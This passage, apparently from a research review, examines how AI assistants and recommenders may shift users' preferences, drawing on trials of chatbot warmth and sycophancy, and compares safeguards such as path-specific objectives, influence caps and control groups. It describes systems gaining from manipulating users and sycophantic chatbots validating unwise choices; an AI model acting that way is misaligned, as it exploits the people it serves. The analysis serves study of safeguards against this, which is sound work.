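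On day 28 the personal group was 24.2 points ahead of the non-personal group in choosing AI, but 11.4 of those points were already there on day 1. If the three groups were of similar size, chance would produce starting differences this large only about once in 300 trials. Exclusions may partly explain the differences, since the analysis dropped more than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled, many of them for missing daily tasks or surveys. If people who dislike confiding in machines were more likely to give up on daily personal conversations, the remaining groups were no longer random. Shi and colleagues adjusted for the first answers, which corrects for the starting gap but not for other differences between the people who stayed. The four-week trial is more trustworthy in this respect because only about 9% of those who started it did not finish.

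Shi and colleagues also found that people whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were more likely to choose AI afterwards. The study didn't randomise validation, so this finding can't confirm a model in which validation causes the shift. People who already enjoy confiding in a chatbot probably share more feelings with it and so receive more validation.

The same researchers ran two experiments with five-minute conversations. Afterwards, 70.1% of people randomly assigned to talk to an AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those assigned to talk to a human. A model in which preferences change slowly can't produce a 25-point gap in five minutes. Shi and colleagues accept that the gap might be a recency effect, in which case the model may still describe lasting preferences correctly, though not what people say right after a conversation.

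Before those conversations, 70% of participants in one experiment and 63% in the other chose the AI, compared with 25% on day 1 of the 28-day trial. One likely reason is that the human in the experiments was a stranger, while people in the trial could think of a friend or a therapist. A designer can't test the prediction that "people will come to prefer AI" until they have chosen the exact question to ask.

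### Three weeks of agreement

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 American adults. Three groups discussed personal dilemmas in 12 sessions, each group with a different version of GPT-4o. The sycophantic version agreed with them, the neutral one took no side and the challenging one argued back. A fourth group had no AI. The researchers chose dilemmas in which the user was doing or considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep, so the effects may be larger than in ordinary use.

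Each week, people rated how inclined they were to take personal problems to their assigned chatbot and to close friends and family. They favored friends and family in all conditions, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic version than with the neutral one. This difference appeared early and persisted for all three weeks. That fits a quick shift in preferences better than a small change in every session, which we would expect to keep widening the difference.

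It may not be a change in preferences at all. In the first survey, the researchers had asked about "an AI chatbot" in general, while the weekly questions were about the participant's own chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that the two questions therefore do not measure the same thing, and they left the first answer out of their main analysis. (Including it leads to the same conclusion.)

The comparison between the two versions still holds, because both groups answered the same weekly questions. But subtracting a person's first answer from their last can't show how far their preferences moved. In the notation of the 2022 recommender model, someone who has always enjoyed agreement would give a sycophantic chatbot a higher score $u^\top x$ in the first week because the item $x$ is different, even though her preferences $u$ have not changed. A preference-dynamics model that predicted no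 change in $u$ could therefore be consistent with the 0.37 points.

The researchers could have avoided this by asking everyone the general question again at the end, as the other two trials did. The no-AI group could have answered that too, whereas it had no assigned chatbot to rate. (What such a group stands for is a further question.)

Two other results show that the choice of measure matters. People who used the sycophantic version were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), but they spent about as much time with others. If a model predicted no effect on time with others, a designer who checked only that prediction would find it correct and miss the difference in satisfaction. That difference needs confirmation, because the researchers had registered satisfaction as an exploratory measure.

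### How far to trust the answers

The usual objection is that people may not act on the preferences they report. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they measured what people said about their preferences, not whom they turned to in their daily lives. The woman in the running example might say she would rather confide in the assistant, then phone her sister anyway. This is a serious problem for a company that wants to forecast usage. It is less serious for someone persuaded by the potato chip example, who never expected behaviour and preference to match. But the designer then needs some other reason to believe the answers, and a single question about a hypothetical future conversation provides little.

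Answers can also come from impulse. If the designer asks straight after a pleasant conversation, the pleasure may colour the answer, and the survey then has the same fault as the logs. In the four-week trial, the warm versions improved people's mood during conversations more than the cold ones did, but this advantage shrank over the month, and warmth had no discernible effect on emotional or social health by the end. Asking on a day without a conversation would be safer. It would also help to ask separate questions, such as how much people enjoy the assistant, how strongly they feel drawn to it, and how much they would like to use it a year from now.

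No trial lasted longer than four weeks, and the models were not new. Two trials used GPT-4o, and Kirk and colleagues describe their Llama model as far smaller than the leading systems of the time. The newest model in these studies is Claude Opus 4.6, which Shi and colleagues used in one of the five-minute experiments. The effects may well go in the same direction with newer assistants, but a designer shouldn't expect them to be the same size, given how much the sizes varied with warmth and topic.

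The participants came from online research panels and were paid to keep to a schedule. In the four-week trial they earned £12 an hour, with bonuses for completing each week, and in the sycophancy trial they got a $10 bonus for finishing all 12 sessions. Ordinary users can stop when they get bored. Without the schedule, some of the people who liked the warm chatbot less each week would probably have dropped it by the second week, and their wish for more might never have developed. Others might have used it for hours a day. A preference-dynamics model for a real product has to predict which users will quit and which will use it heavily, and a trial that pays everyone to turn up cannot test those predictions.

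## The view that safeguards should not depend on a validated model

All the checks so far assume that people have preferences that a model can get right or wrong. In January, the woman in the running example had probably never considered whether she would rather take a quarrel to a machine or to a friend. If a researcher had asked her, she would have worked out an answer on the spot, and different wording might have led her to a different answer. So she may not have had a preference for the model to match.

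Another, more modest reason to avoid relying on a validated model is that, even if the preference exists, nobody may be able to check a model of it well enough to train a system against that model. This doubt calls for different safeguards than the doubt that the preference exists at all.

### Preferences that people build while answering

Many psychologists think that people often construct their preferences while someone is asking about them. Simon et al. (2008) summarise research in which people are unsure of their preferences, hold inconsistent ones and change them in the course of deciding. The best-known evidence comes from experiments with gambles, which Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), reviews. He and Sarah Lichtenstein ran one of them on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, with pairs of bets like this:

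- The safe bet gives an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24.
- The long shot gives a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5.

Each bet is worth 9 chips on average, and people chose the two about equally often. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% of them put a higher price on the long shot, including 87% of those who had chosen the safe bet. These people prefer the safe bet if we go by their choices and the long shot if we go by their prices. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott designed experiments to discredit this result and found it again.

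A model that gives each option one hidden score can't reproduce both answers. Slovic quotes the psychologist David Krantz, who says that perhaps "there exists nothing to be maximized". If that is true of confiding in an assistant, then neither the woman's preferences nor her natural ones exist, so a penalty on the distance between them would not measure anything real.

However, Slovic applies the idea to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. The reversals also disappeared in experimental markets where people repeated the task, got feedback and paid heavily for being inconsistent. By June the woman has decided whom to confide in hundreds of times, so her preference may have settled, although she faces no penalty for inconsistency. If so, she formed it while using the assistant, and it is unclear what earlier preference the assistant could have changed.

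People also construct preferences in predictable ways. Slovic and his colleagues suspected that people overprice long shots because prices and prizes are both sums of money. They predicted fewer preference reversals when the prizes were not cash but items such as cinema passes and dinners, and the reversal rate fell from 41% to 24%. So the strong doubt counts against a single score meant to explain everything a person chooses or says. It doesn't rule out a model that predicts how people will answer a particular question in a particular setting. The designer of such a model then has to justify caring about that question.

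### Preferences that exist but are hard to check

The modest doubt is that training a system against an imperfect model can favor policies whose effects the model underestimates. Suppose a company considers 1,000 policies that would each move people's preferences by 3 points, and the model's estimates contain independent random errors with a standard deviation of half a point. If the designer tests the model on a few policies picked at random, the errors average out to about zero and the model looks accurate. But training selects the policy with the smallest estimated shift, which will be about 1.4 points, so the chosen policy looks less than half as manipulative as it is.

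Real errors are not independent, so the number is only illustrative. But in the 2022 simulation, the learned model missed most of one policy's manipulation, even though that policy had not been trained against the model.

The modest doubt is that a model may estimate preferences inaccurately, a problem that better data would reduce. Someone with this doubt can accept a safeguard that uses a model if the safeguard tolerates the model's errors. The strong doubt is that the preference being estimated does not exist, in which case no amount of data would reveal it. Someone with that doubt needs a safeguard that doesn't refer to a hidden preference score.

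### Taking away the incentive

A path-specific objective removes the system's incentive to change people, so the designer does not have to penalise the change. Farquhar and colleagues treat preferences as a "delicate" part of the world, meaning that it is hard to write a reward for them and easy to manipulate them. They draw a causal influence diagram, in which an arrow from one thing to another means that the first affects the second. In a simplified diagram for the assistant, a reply can affect the reward by two routes:

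- reply → the user's preferences → reward
- reply → everything else → reward

By an earlier theorem that they use, a system can have an incentive to control preferences only if a chain of arrows runs from its action through the preferences to its reward. The objective therefore deletes that chain. It scores a reply $a$ as

$$U\big(a,\ Z_{\bar a}\big),$$

where $U$ is the total reward and $Z_{\bar a}$ stands for the preferences the user would have had after some default reply $\bar a$. Whatever the actual reply would do to her preferences doesn't count.

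Suppose reserved replies earn 4 points a month, and warm replies earn the woman's score for confiding in an AI that month. Her score starts at 3 and rises by one point after each month of warmth. Ordinary training produces warm replies, because they earn 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 + 8 = 33 points over six months, against 24 for reserved ones. If the objective holds her score at 3, warm replies earn only 18 points, so training produces reserved ones.

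Holding her score at 3 involves an assumption about how it would have changed naturally. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three baselines for $Z_{\bar a}$. Using a default policy requires a good enough simulation of the whole system, and using a rule requires knowing how preferences tend to evolve. Freezing preferences requires a record of the initial ones and an expectation that they would not have changed much.

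Experiments can't supply the missing values for effects that take more than one step. Suppose the assistant helps the woman make peace with her sister in January. The peace affects later rewards directly, because she has fewer quarrels to discuss, and also through her preferences, because she has gained someone to confide in. To score the January reply, the designer must combine the direct effect of the peace with the preferences of a woman who is still quarrelling. No real person is in both situations at once. A simulator can calculate the combination, but estimating it for real people requires further assumptions.

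Even so, a wrong guess does less damage in a path-specific objective than in a penalty, where it rewards the system for moving people towards the wrong preferences. Farquhar and colleagues point out that with a path-specific objective, even an inaccurate guess removes the incentive to change people's preferences, as long as the guess doesn't depend on the action being scored. If the guess is wrong, the system will still serve preferences that its users do not have.

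Serving the wrong preferences can still change people by accident. Suppose the woman would have stayed at 3 without the assistant, but the designer's rule predicts that she will rise by half a point a month. The rule puts her above 4 from the fourth month, so training produces warm replies for the last three months. These replies raise her actual score from 3 to 6, which is what the rule predicts for the end of June. A designer who checked the rule against her June score would conclude that it was right.

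Freezing her score at its January value avoids this error, but the assistant then ignores genuine changes, such as new needs after her move. In another version, the designer freezes her score at its current value each time the assistant chooses a reply. The assistant can then adapt to genuine changes, but it also adapts to changes it has caused. If a faulty update made it warm for two months, her score would rise to 5, and from then on warm replies would earn more than reserved ones.

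Farquhar and colleagues tested the three baselines on a simulated recommender. All three reduced drift by similar amounts, with little loss of accuracy. Simulating a default policy did only slightly better than freezing. This is some evidence that a crude baseline can be good enough, but the simulated preferences all followed one simple rule.

The method also assumes that preferences are stable, meaning that a system with no incentive to change them is unlikely to do harm by accident. The paper's own simulation violated this assumption, because users became more interested in whatever they saw. The paper notes that one counterexample can disprove stability but that nobody knows how to prove it. A company could look for accidental changes by comparing people who use an assistant trained this way with people who don't. As with any holdout, the company would need to know what the comparison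 group represents.

### Capping the change

Bounded influence, the cap that Kanwal and Tran use instead of a penalty, limits how far a system may move people, whatever its incentives. If $\Delta_t$ is the distance at time $t$ between the expected preferences under a policy and those under a reference policy, the policy must satisfy

$$\sum_t \Delta_t \le B \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta_t \le \delta_{\max}\ \text{ for every } t.$$

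The total depends on both the size of a gap and how long it lasts. A gap of one point that lasts six months uses 6 units of the budget $B$, while a gap that grows by 0.1 points a month over the same period uses 0.1 + 0.2 + … + 0.6 = 2.1. Kanwal and Tran intend $\delta_{\max}$ to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits the size of the gap at any moment. If $\delta_{\max}$ is 1, a policy may move people by one point in the first month. To limit speed, the designer would have to cap how much the gap grows from one month to the next.

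The cap depends on a correct baseline as much as the penalty does. In the opening example, a warm policy left the woman at 6 in June and a reserved one left her at 3. A cap of one point allows only the warm policy if the model predicts a baseline of 6, and only the reserved one if it predicts 3. If the model predicts 6 but she would have stayed at 3, the cap prohibits the policy that leaves her at 3.

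A cap helps if the designer knows how wrong the prediction could be. If the prediction is within $e$ points of the truth, a policy that stays within $\delta$ of the prediction stays within $\delta + e$ of the truth. A designer who would accept a gap of 1 point from the truth, and whose predictions are never off by more than 0.6, can set the cap at 0.4. If the error could exceed 1 point, no cap can guarantee an acceptable gap. The designer can only learn the bound on the error through the kind of validation that the cap was meant to make unnecessary.

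For cases where preferences are hidden, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing the choices people would make in a fixed setting. The designer could describe the same quarrel to users of both policies and record whom they would turn to. If 73% choose the assistant under one policy and 50% under the other, the gap is 23 percentage points. The designer can measure this gap without deciding whether the 73% reflects a mild preference or a stronger one that people follow less consistently.

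This proposal answers the strong doubt better than the others here because it aims to protect the choice itself. However, the casino experiment suggests that a policy could change people's answers in one setting but not in another, so the result depends on which setting the designer picks. Fixing the setting removes the hidden score, but the designer still needs a claim about natural change, because they have to know what people choose under the reference policy, either by observing people who live under it or by predicting their choices.

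Kanwal and Tran don't present bounded influence as a way to avoid modelling. They write that preference evolution "must be learned rather than assumed", and they leave open the reference policy, the limits and the measure of distance. They also think systems with small and temporary effects on people may need less elaborate safeguards. That is sensible, but someone has to find out which systems have only such effects.

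### Objectives that need no baseline

Some objectives don't require a comparison with a reference policy. The 2024 framework by Carroll and colleagues makes it possible to compare these objectives. In the framework, preferences change over time, and the system's actions can affect them. Each set of preferences a person might have comes with its own reward function, which assigns a value to any action, including actions the system takes while she has different preferences. The designer has to decide which of these reward functions to use when evaluating the system's actions.

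In the paper's main example, an AI system can turn Bob into a believer in conspiracy theories by showing them to him. At first Bob rates seeing them at −100 and being left alone at 10. As a believer, he rates seeing them at 100 and being left alone at −100. If each step is scored by his preferences at that moment, showing him conspiracy theories for three steps gives a total of −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, compared with 30 for leaving him alone. If every step is scored by his initial preferences, showing him the theories gives a total of −300.

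The framework covers eight objectives.

| Objective | Whose ratings count | Compares with inaction? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | No | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person at the end | No | Rewards any change people end up approving of |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | No | Can hold people to wishes they would have outgrown |
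| Myopic reward | The person now, one step ahead | No | Can't plan, and can still favour clickbait |
| Privileged reward | An ideal the designer chooses | No | The designer decides what people should want |
| Natural shifts | The person as she would have become | Yes | Gives up on improving on natural change |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if preferences develop as under inaction | Yes | May allow little except inaction |
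| ParetoUD | Every set of preferences the person could come to have | Yes | May allow only inaction |

Of the five objectives that avoid a baseline, initial reward looks the most useful against manipulation, because the company can record people's preferences before they start using the system. But serving those preferences can change people for the worse. Carroll and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that follows his initial preferences encourages him to become a poet and keeps encouraging him after he becomes miserable.

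ParetoUD, the paper's own proposal, accepts a policy only if every set of preferences the person could reach rates it at least as highly as inaction. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that no other passing policy improves on. In Bob's case only inaction passes, because the Bob who has never believed in conspiracy theories rates every other policy below it. In another example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. All of Taylor's possible future selves rate staying stuck as the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career.

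ParetoUD uses inaction as a baseline, but it needs less information about natural change than a penalty does. The designer needs to list the preferences a person could develop, but not forecast which ones she would have developed. If the designer is unsure whether to include a preference, including it is the more cautious choice because it makes a policy harder to approve. The designer still has to predict how the person's life would go without the system, which depends partly on what she would come to want. An assistant designed this way might also do very little, since almost anything it does will go against some preference its user could develop.

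Carroll and colleagues assume throughout that the designer knows which preferences people can have and how actions change those preferences. They acknowledge that in practice the designer would have to learn both. So an objective without a baseline can still depend on a model of how preferences change, for instance if the company trains the system on simulated users.

### Whether a simple guess is safer

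Those who want validation reply that each of these safeguards contains a guess about change, and that being simple does not make the guess more accurate. Freezing preferences assumes that people would not have changed much, and a cap of one point assumes that a one-point change is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues similarly argue that most systems will affect people's preferences whether or not anyone intends it, so declining to model the effect does not remove it. They compare this approach to trying to make an algorithm fair by withholding the characteristics it might discriminate on.

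The reply is right about accuracy, but it leaves out whether training can exploit the guess. In the example with 1,000 policies, training selected the policy whose effect the model underestimated most. Training can't exploit a score that the company recorded in January in this way, because nothing the assistant does later can change it. The frozen score may be wrong, and the assistant may serve people badly as a result, but training won't make the error larger. For someone with the modest doubt, this is a good reason to prefer a path-specific objective with frozen preferences to a penalty based on a learned model.

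The other alternatives mostly change which assumption the designer has to defend. With a cap, the designer must defend a bound on the model's error. With final or privileged reward, the designer no longer has to estimate what people would have wanted, but must decide whose wants should count, which no experiment can determine.

Even a perfectly validated model of preference change wouldn't settle which influences are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues describe an AI trainer that can nudge Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the sofa, to exercise. She dislikes the nudge beforehand and approves of it afterwards. Her ratings change in exactly the same way as Bob's, so an objective that uses only the ratings and how they change must treat the two cases alike. Yet many people would accept the nudge to exercise and object to the conspiracy theories in Bob's case. This is a reason not to rely on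 the model alone, but it doesn't show that a designer can do without one.

If the reference is a version of the assistant that people can use, such as last year's, a company can enforce a cap without a model to predict anyone's preferences. It keeps a holdout group on the old version, regularly compares both groups' choices in a fixed setting, and withdraws the new version if the gap exceeds the cap. But the company would discover a harmful change only after some users had undergone it, so it would still need something like frozen preferences during training to make such changes less likely.

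## Does a control group show how preferences would have changed?

A control group shows how preferences change under the conditions its members lived in, which can differ from the baseline the designer intended. For example, if a company keeps a random group of users on last year's assistant, it learns how preferences develop with that assistant. This is natural change only if that assistant is the intended baseline. Even a perfect control group gives only an average, and the designer may want to know what happened to one person.

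### What each control leaves in place

Suppose that after a year with a warm assistant, 40% of people would rather confide in an AI than in a friend. The figure is 38% among people with last year's version, 33% among people who tried an assistant once, and 30% among people with no access. The warm assistant has then raised that share by 2, 7 or 10 percentage points, depending on which group is the control. Each result is correct under a different definition of natural change.

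| Control condition | What it leaves in place | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Random recommendations | A feed, with nobody choosing what is in it | The effect of selecting items |
| Older algorithm | Whatever the old version does to people | The effect of the updates |
| Chronological feed | The accounts people already follow | The effect of ranking and of posts from accounts they don't follow |
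| Single exposure | A first impression | The effect of repeated use |
| No access | Rival products, and other people who have access | The effect of having the product at all |

Carroll and colleagues describe random recommendations as an approximation to having no recommender. But someone without a feed would spend her evening reading or phoning her sister rather than watching randomly chosen videos, and those activities can change her preferences too.

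People in a "no access" group may still use AI elsewhere. The three-week trial of a sycophantic chatbot included a no-AI group, but unless its members also gave up the chatbots on their own phones, the group represented ordinary life with whatever AI people already used.

In the 28-day trial with OpenAI, even the non-personal group talked to ChatGPT every day, so comparing the groups leaves out any effect of daily use itself. In the personal group, the share who would choose AI for personal issues rose by 11.6 points. The trial doesn't show how that share would have changed that month among people with no chatbot. If it would have risen by 3 points, perhaps because friends were recommending chatbots, then personal conversations added 8.6 points relative to no chatbot. If it would have fallen by 3 points, they added 14.6.

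A control condition can also change people's preferences. In the five-minute experiments by Shi and colleagues, the control group talked to another participant, who had the same instructions to be supportive as the AI. About two-thirds of participants chose the AI beforehand. Afterwards, 70.1% of the AI group chose it, compared with 45.5% of the control group. If the two groups started out alike, most of the gap arose because the control group moved away from AI, while the AI group hardly changed. This comparison is rough because the first question was about the upcoming conversation and the second was about future ones. A designer who treated the control group as the baseline would then wrongly attribute most of the gap to a change in the AI group.

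A company could run two or three control groups instead of one and look hardest at policies that move people away from all of them. This applies an idea from Carroll and colleagues, who present their baselines as an incomplete list of changes that a designer is willing to trust, and who treat a policy that departs from the list as needing investigation.

### The feed on X, switched on and switched off

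Taking a system away from people is a different baseline from never having given it to them, and an experiment on X shows how much the results can differ. In 2023, X let its users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 who finished, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed before the study and 3,759 had been using the algorithmic one.

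Among the chronological users, those who switched to the algorithm ended up 0.12 standard deviations more conservative than those who stayed, on an index of policy priorities and views on current news. Among the algorithm's existing users, switching it off made no detectable difference (0.02 standard deviations, $p = 0.45$). The two effects probably differ, because a rough calculation from the published figures puts them nearly three standard errors apart. The fact that only one of them is significant wouldn't be enough to show this.

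The likely reason is that people kept following the accounts they had found through the algorithm. Chronological users who switched to it were more likely to follow a conservative account afterwards (11.7% against 8.0%). Gauthier and colleagues also compared what people's chronological feeds would have contained at the end. Conservative accounts' share of posts was 9 percentage points higher (60% in relative terms) for people who had spent the seven weeks on the algorithm. So the chronological feed of someone who used to have the algorithm still partly reflects the algorithm's effect on whom she follows.

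This is a problem for a company that builds its control group by taking an assistant away from existing users. If the assistant has already led a woman to see less of her friends, taking it away doesn't restore those friendships. The company would find little difference between the groups and might conclude that the assistant never had much influence. Assigning people to groups at sign-up, as Facebook does, avoids this problem.

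Gauthier and colleagues cannot rule out another explanation, that people who had chosen different feeds before the study may react differently to the same posts. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older and more often had a college degree. Reweighting the groups to match on such characteristics left the results much the same, but people who go to the trouble of turning an algorithm off may also differ in ways nobody measured, such as how much they want to be in control.

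Participants also did not always use the feed they were assigned. About one in seven said they did not mostly keep to it. This would normally make the groups look more alike than if everyone had complied, but the estimates were very similar for people who said they had.

A designer could also find that Facebook changed people's politics or that it didn't, depending on whether the control group had a chronological feed or no access at all. During the 2020 US election, an experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no detectable effect on political attitudes from replacing the algorithm with a chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues note that studies in which people deactivated Facebook did find some political effects. Deactivation in 2018 reduced polarisation, and deactivation during the 2020 election reduced reported net votes for Trump, although that result missed its preregistered threshold.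 Unlike switching to a chronological feed, deactivation removes the followed accounts along with the algorithm's ranking.

### A control that changed during the experiment

The 2020 experiment on Meta's platforms had another problem with its control group, which kept the ordinary feed. Guess and colleagues ran the experiment on 23,000 consenting users on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton SPIA (2023). Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies* reports that, on Facebook, the chronological feed raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds and cut exposure to uncivil content by almost half. The increase in untrustworthy content made the ordinary algorithm look like a protection against misinformation.

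But Meta was changing that algorithm at the time. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the feed around the election to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. Using a separate dataset from Meta, they found that such sources' share of news views fell by about 24% from election day until early March.

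We can estimate roughly how much this matters. Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower with the algorithm than with the chronological feed. The emergency period covered about 50 of the experiment's 90 days. If the emergency changes cut the algorithmic feed's share by 24% on those days and did not affect the chronological feed, the ordinary algorithm would have shown about 32% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, not 41%. If the changes had applied throughout, the figure would be 22%. These numbers are only illustrative, because the two studies define untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues add that election misinformation may have surged at the same time, in which case the changes reduced the share by more than 24% from what it would otherwise have been.

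The experiment still shows what happened to people who had the chronological feed instead of Facebook's feed in those months. Its results, including the finding on political attitudes, are weaker evidence about Facebook's feed in ordinary months. A preference-dynamics model fitted to ordinary months could fail to predict the control group's answers and still be right about ordinary months.

The researchers had registered their plans, but platforms don't register changes to their algorithms, and the public still doesn't know when most of the 63 changes were made or what effects they had. According to Courthouse News, an independent observer told the editor of *Science* that the researchers had not discussed the changes much, while Meta said it had been open about them. Bagchi and colleagues worry that a company could improve its algorithm when it knows outsiders are studying it. A company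 testing its own model has less reason to do that, but its safety team may well change the assistant mid-trial for good reasons. The trial's designer should decide beforehand whether such changes reach the control group, because either choice affects what the group represents.

### When other people have the assistant

People in a holdout group live among others who have the product. Suppose the woman in the running example is in the holdout, but most of her friends have the assistant and have started telling it their troubles. They phone her less, and she gets out of the habit of phoning them. Her preferences have changed because of the assistant, although she has never used it.

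Let $W$ be 1 for someone who has the assistant and 0 for someone who doesn't, and let $q$ be the share of the people around her who have it. Suppose the percentage of people who prefer to confide in an AI is

$$22 + 10\,W + 8\,q.$$

If nearly everyone has the assistant, $q$ is close to 1, so the control group is at 30% and the exposed group at 40%. The trial finds an effect of 10 points. But if the assistant had never been released, the figure would have been 22%, so its total effect is 18 points. "Without the assistant" can reasonably mean that one person goes without it while others use it, which gives 30%, or that the whole society goes without it, which gives 22%. An individually randomised holdout can estimate only the 30% figure.

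To learn about the second, a company could withhold the assistant from whole towns or whole groups of friends, although friends in other towns would still have it. This design needs more people, because people in the same town resemble each other and so each adds less information. With $m$ people per town and a correlation of $r$ between people in the same town, the company needs $1 + (m-1)r$ times as many people. With 1,000 people per town and a correlation of only 0.01, that is about 11 times as many, so the 9,800 per arm from the earlier holdout example become about 108,000.

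### When the system learns and the person stays the same

Behaviour in the treated group can also be a misleading measure of preference change. A recommender or an assistant learns about its users as they use it, and what it learns can change their behaviour for months without changing what they want.

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms had 28 celebrities record clips that told viewers to go to bed. For about a week, the platform gave these clips a small ranking boost between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users, and turned the boost off for each user once they had received a clip. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 controls. The treated group used the app 14.75% more at night than the controls during the campaign, and 3.6% more eight weeks later.

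Luo and colleagues think the clips changed the recommender rather than users' preferences. The recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. It learned from their reactions to the clips and kept recommending related videos after the campaign ended. Someone fitting a preference-dynamics model to these data might instead infer that the clips had given people a lasting taste for watching late at night.

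To test this, they split the share of viewing that goes to each kind of content into two parts:

$$\text{played} = \text{recommended} \times \text{conversion rate},$$

where the conversion rate is how often people watch what the app recommends. Recommendations shifted most towards the categories that fans of celebrity content already tended to see. In the eight weeks after the campaign, for instance, the share of games in people's recommendations was 3.9% higher than in the control group. Conversion rates rose in almost every category, with no clear relation to celebrity content. If the clips had simply worked as advertising for celebrities, one would expect conversion rates to follow the same pattern as the recommendations.

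I would not treat this as settled.

 

The recommender would also have moved towards celebrity content if people had grown to like it more, because it responds to what they watch. The rise in conversion rates could mean that the app had got better at picking videos within each category, as Luo and colleagues believe, or that people had come to like the app more in general. Live-stream viewing, which the feed's recommender doesn't control, stayed the same, which is some evidence against the second explanation. Luo and colleagues also expected recommendations to shift most for people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates fit that pattern, but the differences between the groups are small enough to be due to chance. The effect is also surprisingly large, as the estimates imply that late-night use nearly doubled among people who saw a clip because of the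 boost.

If their explanation is even partly right, an anti-manipulation objective that infers preferences from viewing would penalise the recommender for learning what people already liked.

The same learning can affect the control group, because the recommender trains on everyone's data. What it learned from treated users may have changed what it showed the controls, and 2.26% of the controls received a clip anyway. Luo and colleagues argue that both problems make the groups more alike, so the true effect is, if anything, larger than their estimate. Both were probably small, since 90% of users were untreated. They would not be small for an assistant that 99% of users have, if the holdout group used a restricted version that kept learning from the same conversations.

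### Why Google's design needs a change

Google's cookie-cookie-day design, named for the browser cookies Google used to identify people, compares long-exposed users with newly exposed ones. It has the same difficulty when the system is personalised. The two groups don't really get the same treatment on the day of the comparison, because the system has much more data about one group than the other.

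In the earlier example, the group that had used the assistant since January brought it 60% of their personal problems, and the group that got it in July brought it 45%. This 15-point gap is $\delta + \kappa$, where $\delta$ is the effect of what the users have learned and $\kappa$ is the effect of what the assistant has learned about them. The January group may be confiding more only because the assistant remembers the sister's name and the history of the quarrel.

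Munro and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Estimation of User Learning in Personalized Systems*, show that the cookie-cookie-day design is biased when there is personalisation. They solve this by randomising the personalisation as well as the treatment, so that the two kinds of learning vary separately. The company could do the same by wiping the assistant's memory of a random half of the January users just before the comparison. If those users then take 51% of their problems to the assistant, its memory accounts for 60 − 51 = 9 points, and the change in the users accounts for 51 − 45 = 6.

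People notice when the assistant's memory is wiped. A woman who has to explain her family again may be annoyed enough to phone a friend instead, which would make $\delta$ look too small. The company could instead give some users an assistant without a memory from the start, but then their experience over the six months would also be different. A third option is to measure the preference with something the assistant can't personalise, such as a question about AI in general.

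### What ten points say about one person

Suppose the company has the control it wants, nothing leaks, and 30% of the control group and 40% of the exposed group prefer to confide in an AI. Given these results, the assistant could have changed the minds of anywhere from 10% to 70% of people.

Each person belongs to one of four types, depending on what they would prefer with the assistant and without it. The trial shows how many people prefer AI in each condition, but not how many would prefer it in both.

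| Type | Fewest people moved | Most people moved |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers AI either way | 30% | 0% |
| Moved towards AI | 10% | 40% |
| Moved away from AI | 0% | 30% |
| Prefers a friend either way | 60% | 30% |

Both columns give 40% with the assistant and 30% without it. In general, if $p_1$ is the share who prefer AI in the exposed group and $p_0$ the share in the control group, the share $b$ whom the assistant moved towards AI satisfies

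$$\max(0,\ p_1 - p_0)\ \le\ b\ \le\ \min(p_1,\ 1 - p_0).$$

Anyone who moved towards AI must prefer AI when exposed and a friend when unexposed. Only 40% of people prefer AI when exposed, and only 70% prefer a friend when unexposed, so $b$, the share who moved towards AI, is at most 40%. The share who moved away is $b - (p_1 - p_0)$, which here is between 0% and 30%.

If the company assumed that the assistant never puts anyone off AI, it could conclude that exactly 10% changed their preferences. But some people surely try confiding in a machine and decide they would rather not do it again.

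The bounds also give a range of probabilities for one person. Suppose the woman was in the exposed group and prefers AI in June. Out of every 100 people in that group, 40 have that preference, and the assistant changed the preferences of at least 10 of them and possibly all 40. If the designer knows nothing else about her, the probability that the assistant changed her preference is between 25% and 100%.

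An average effect of zero leaves even more room for individual changes that cancel out. On X, 23.4% of the people who stayed on the algorithm thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 22.4% of those who switched it off. That difference could easily be chance. Taken at face value, the two figures are compatible with switching off the algorithm changing the minds of nearly half of all participants, in opposite directions. That is implausible because we know how stubborn political views generally are, but we know much less about confiding in chatbots.

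### Narrowing the bounds with subgroups

If the company has information about participants from before the trial, it can work out the bounds for each subgroup, such as those who live alone and those who don't, and add them up.

| | Control | Exposed | Moved towards AI | Moved away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live alone | 50% | 75% | 25–50% | 0–25% |
| Live with others | 10% | 5% | 0–5% | 5–10% |
| Everyone | 30% | 40% | 12.5–27.5% | 2.5–17.5% |

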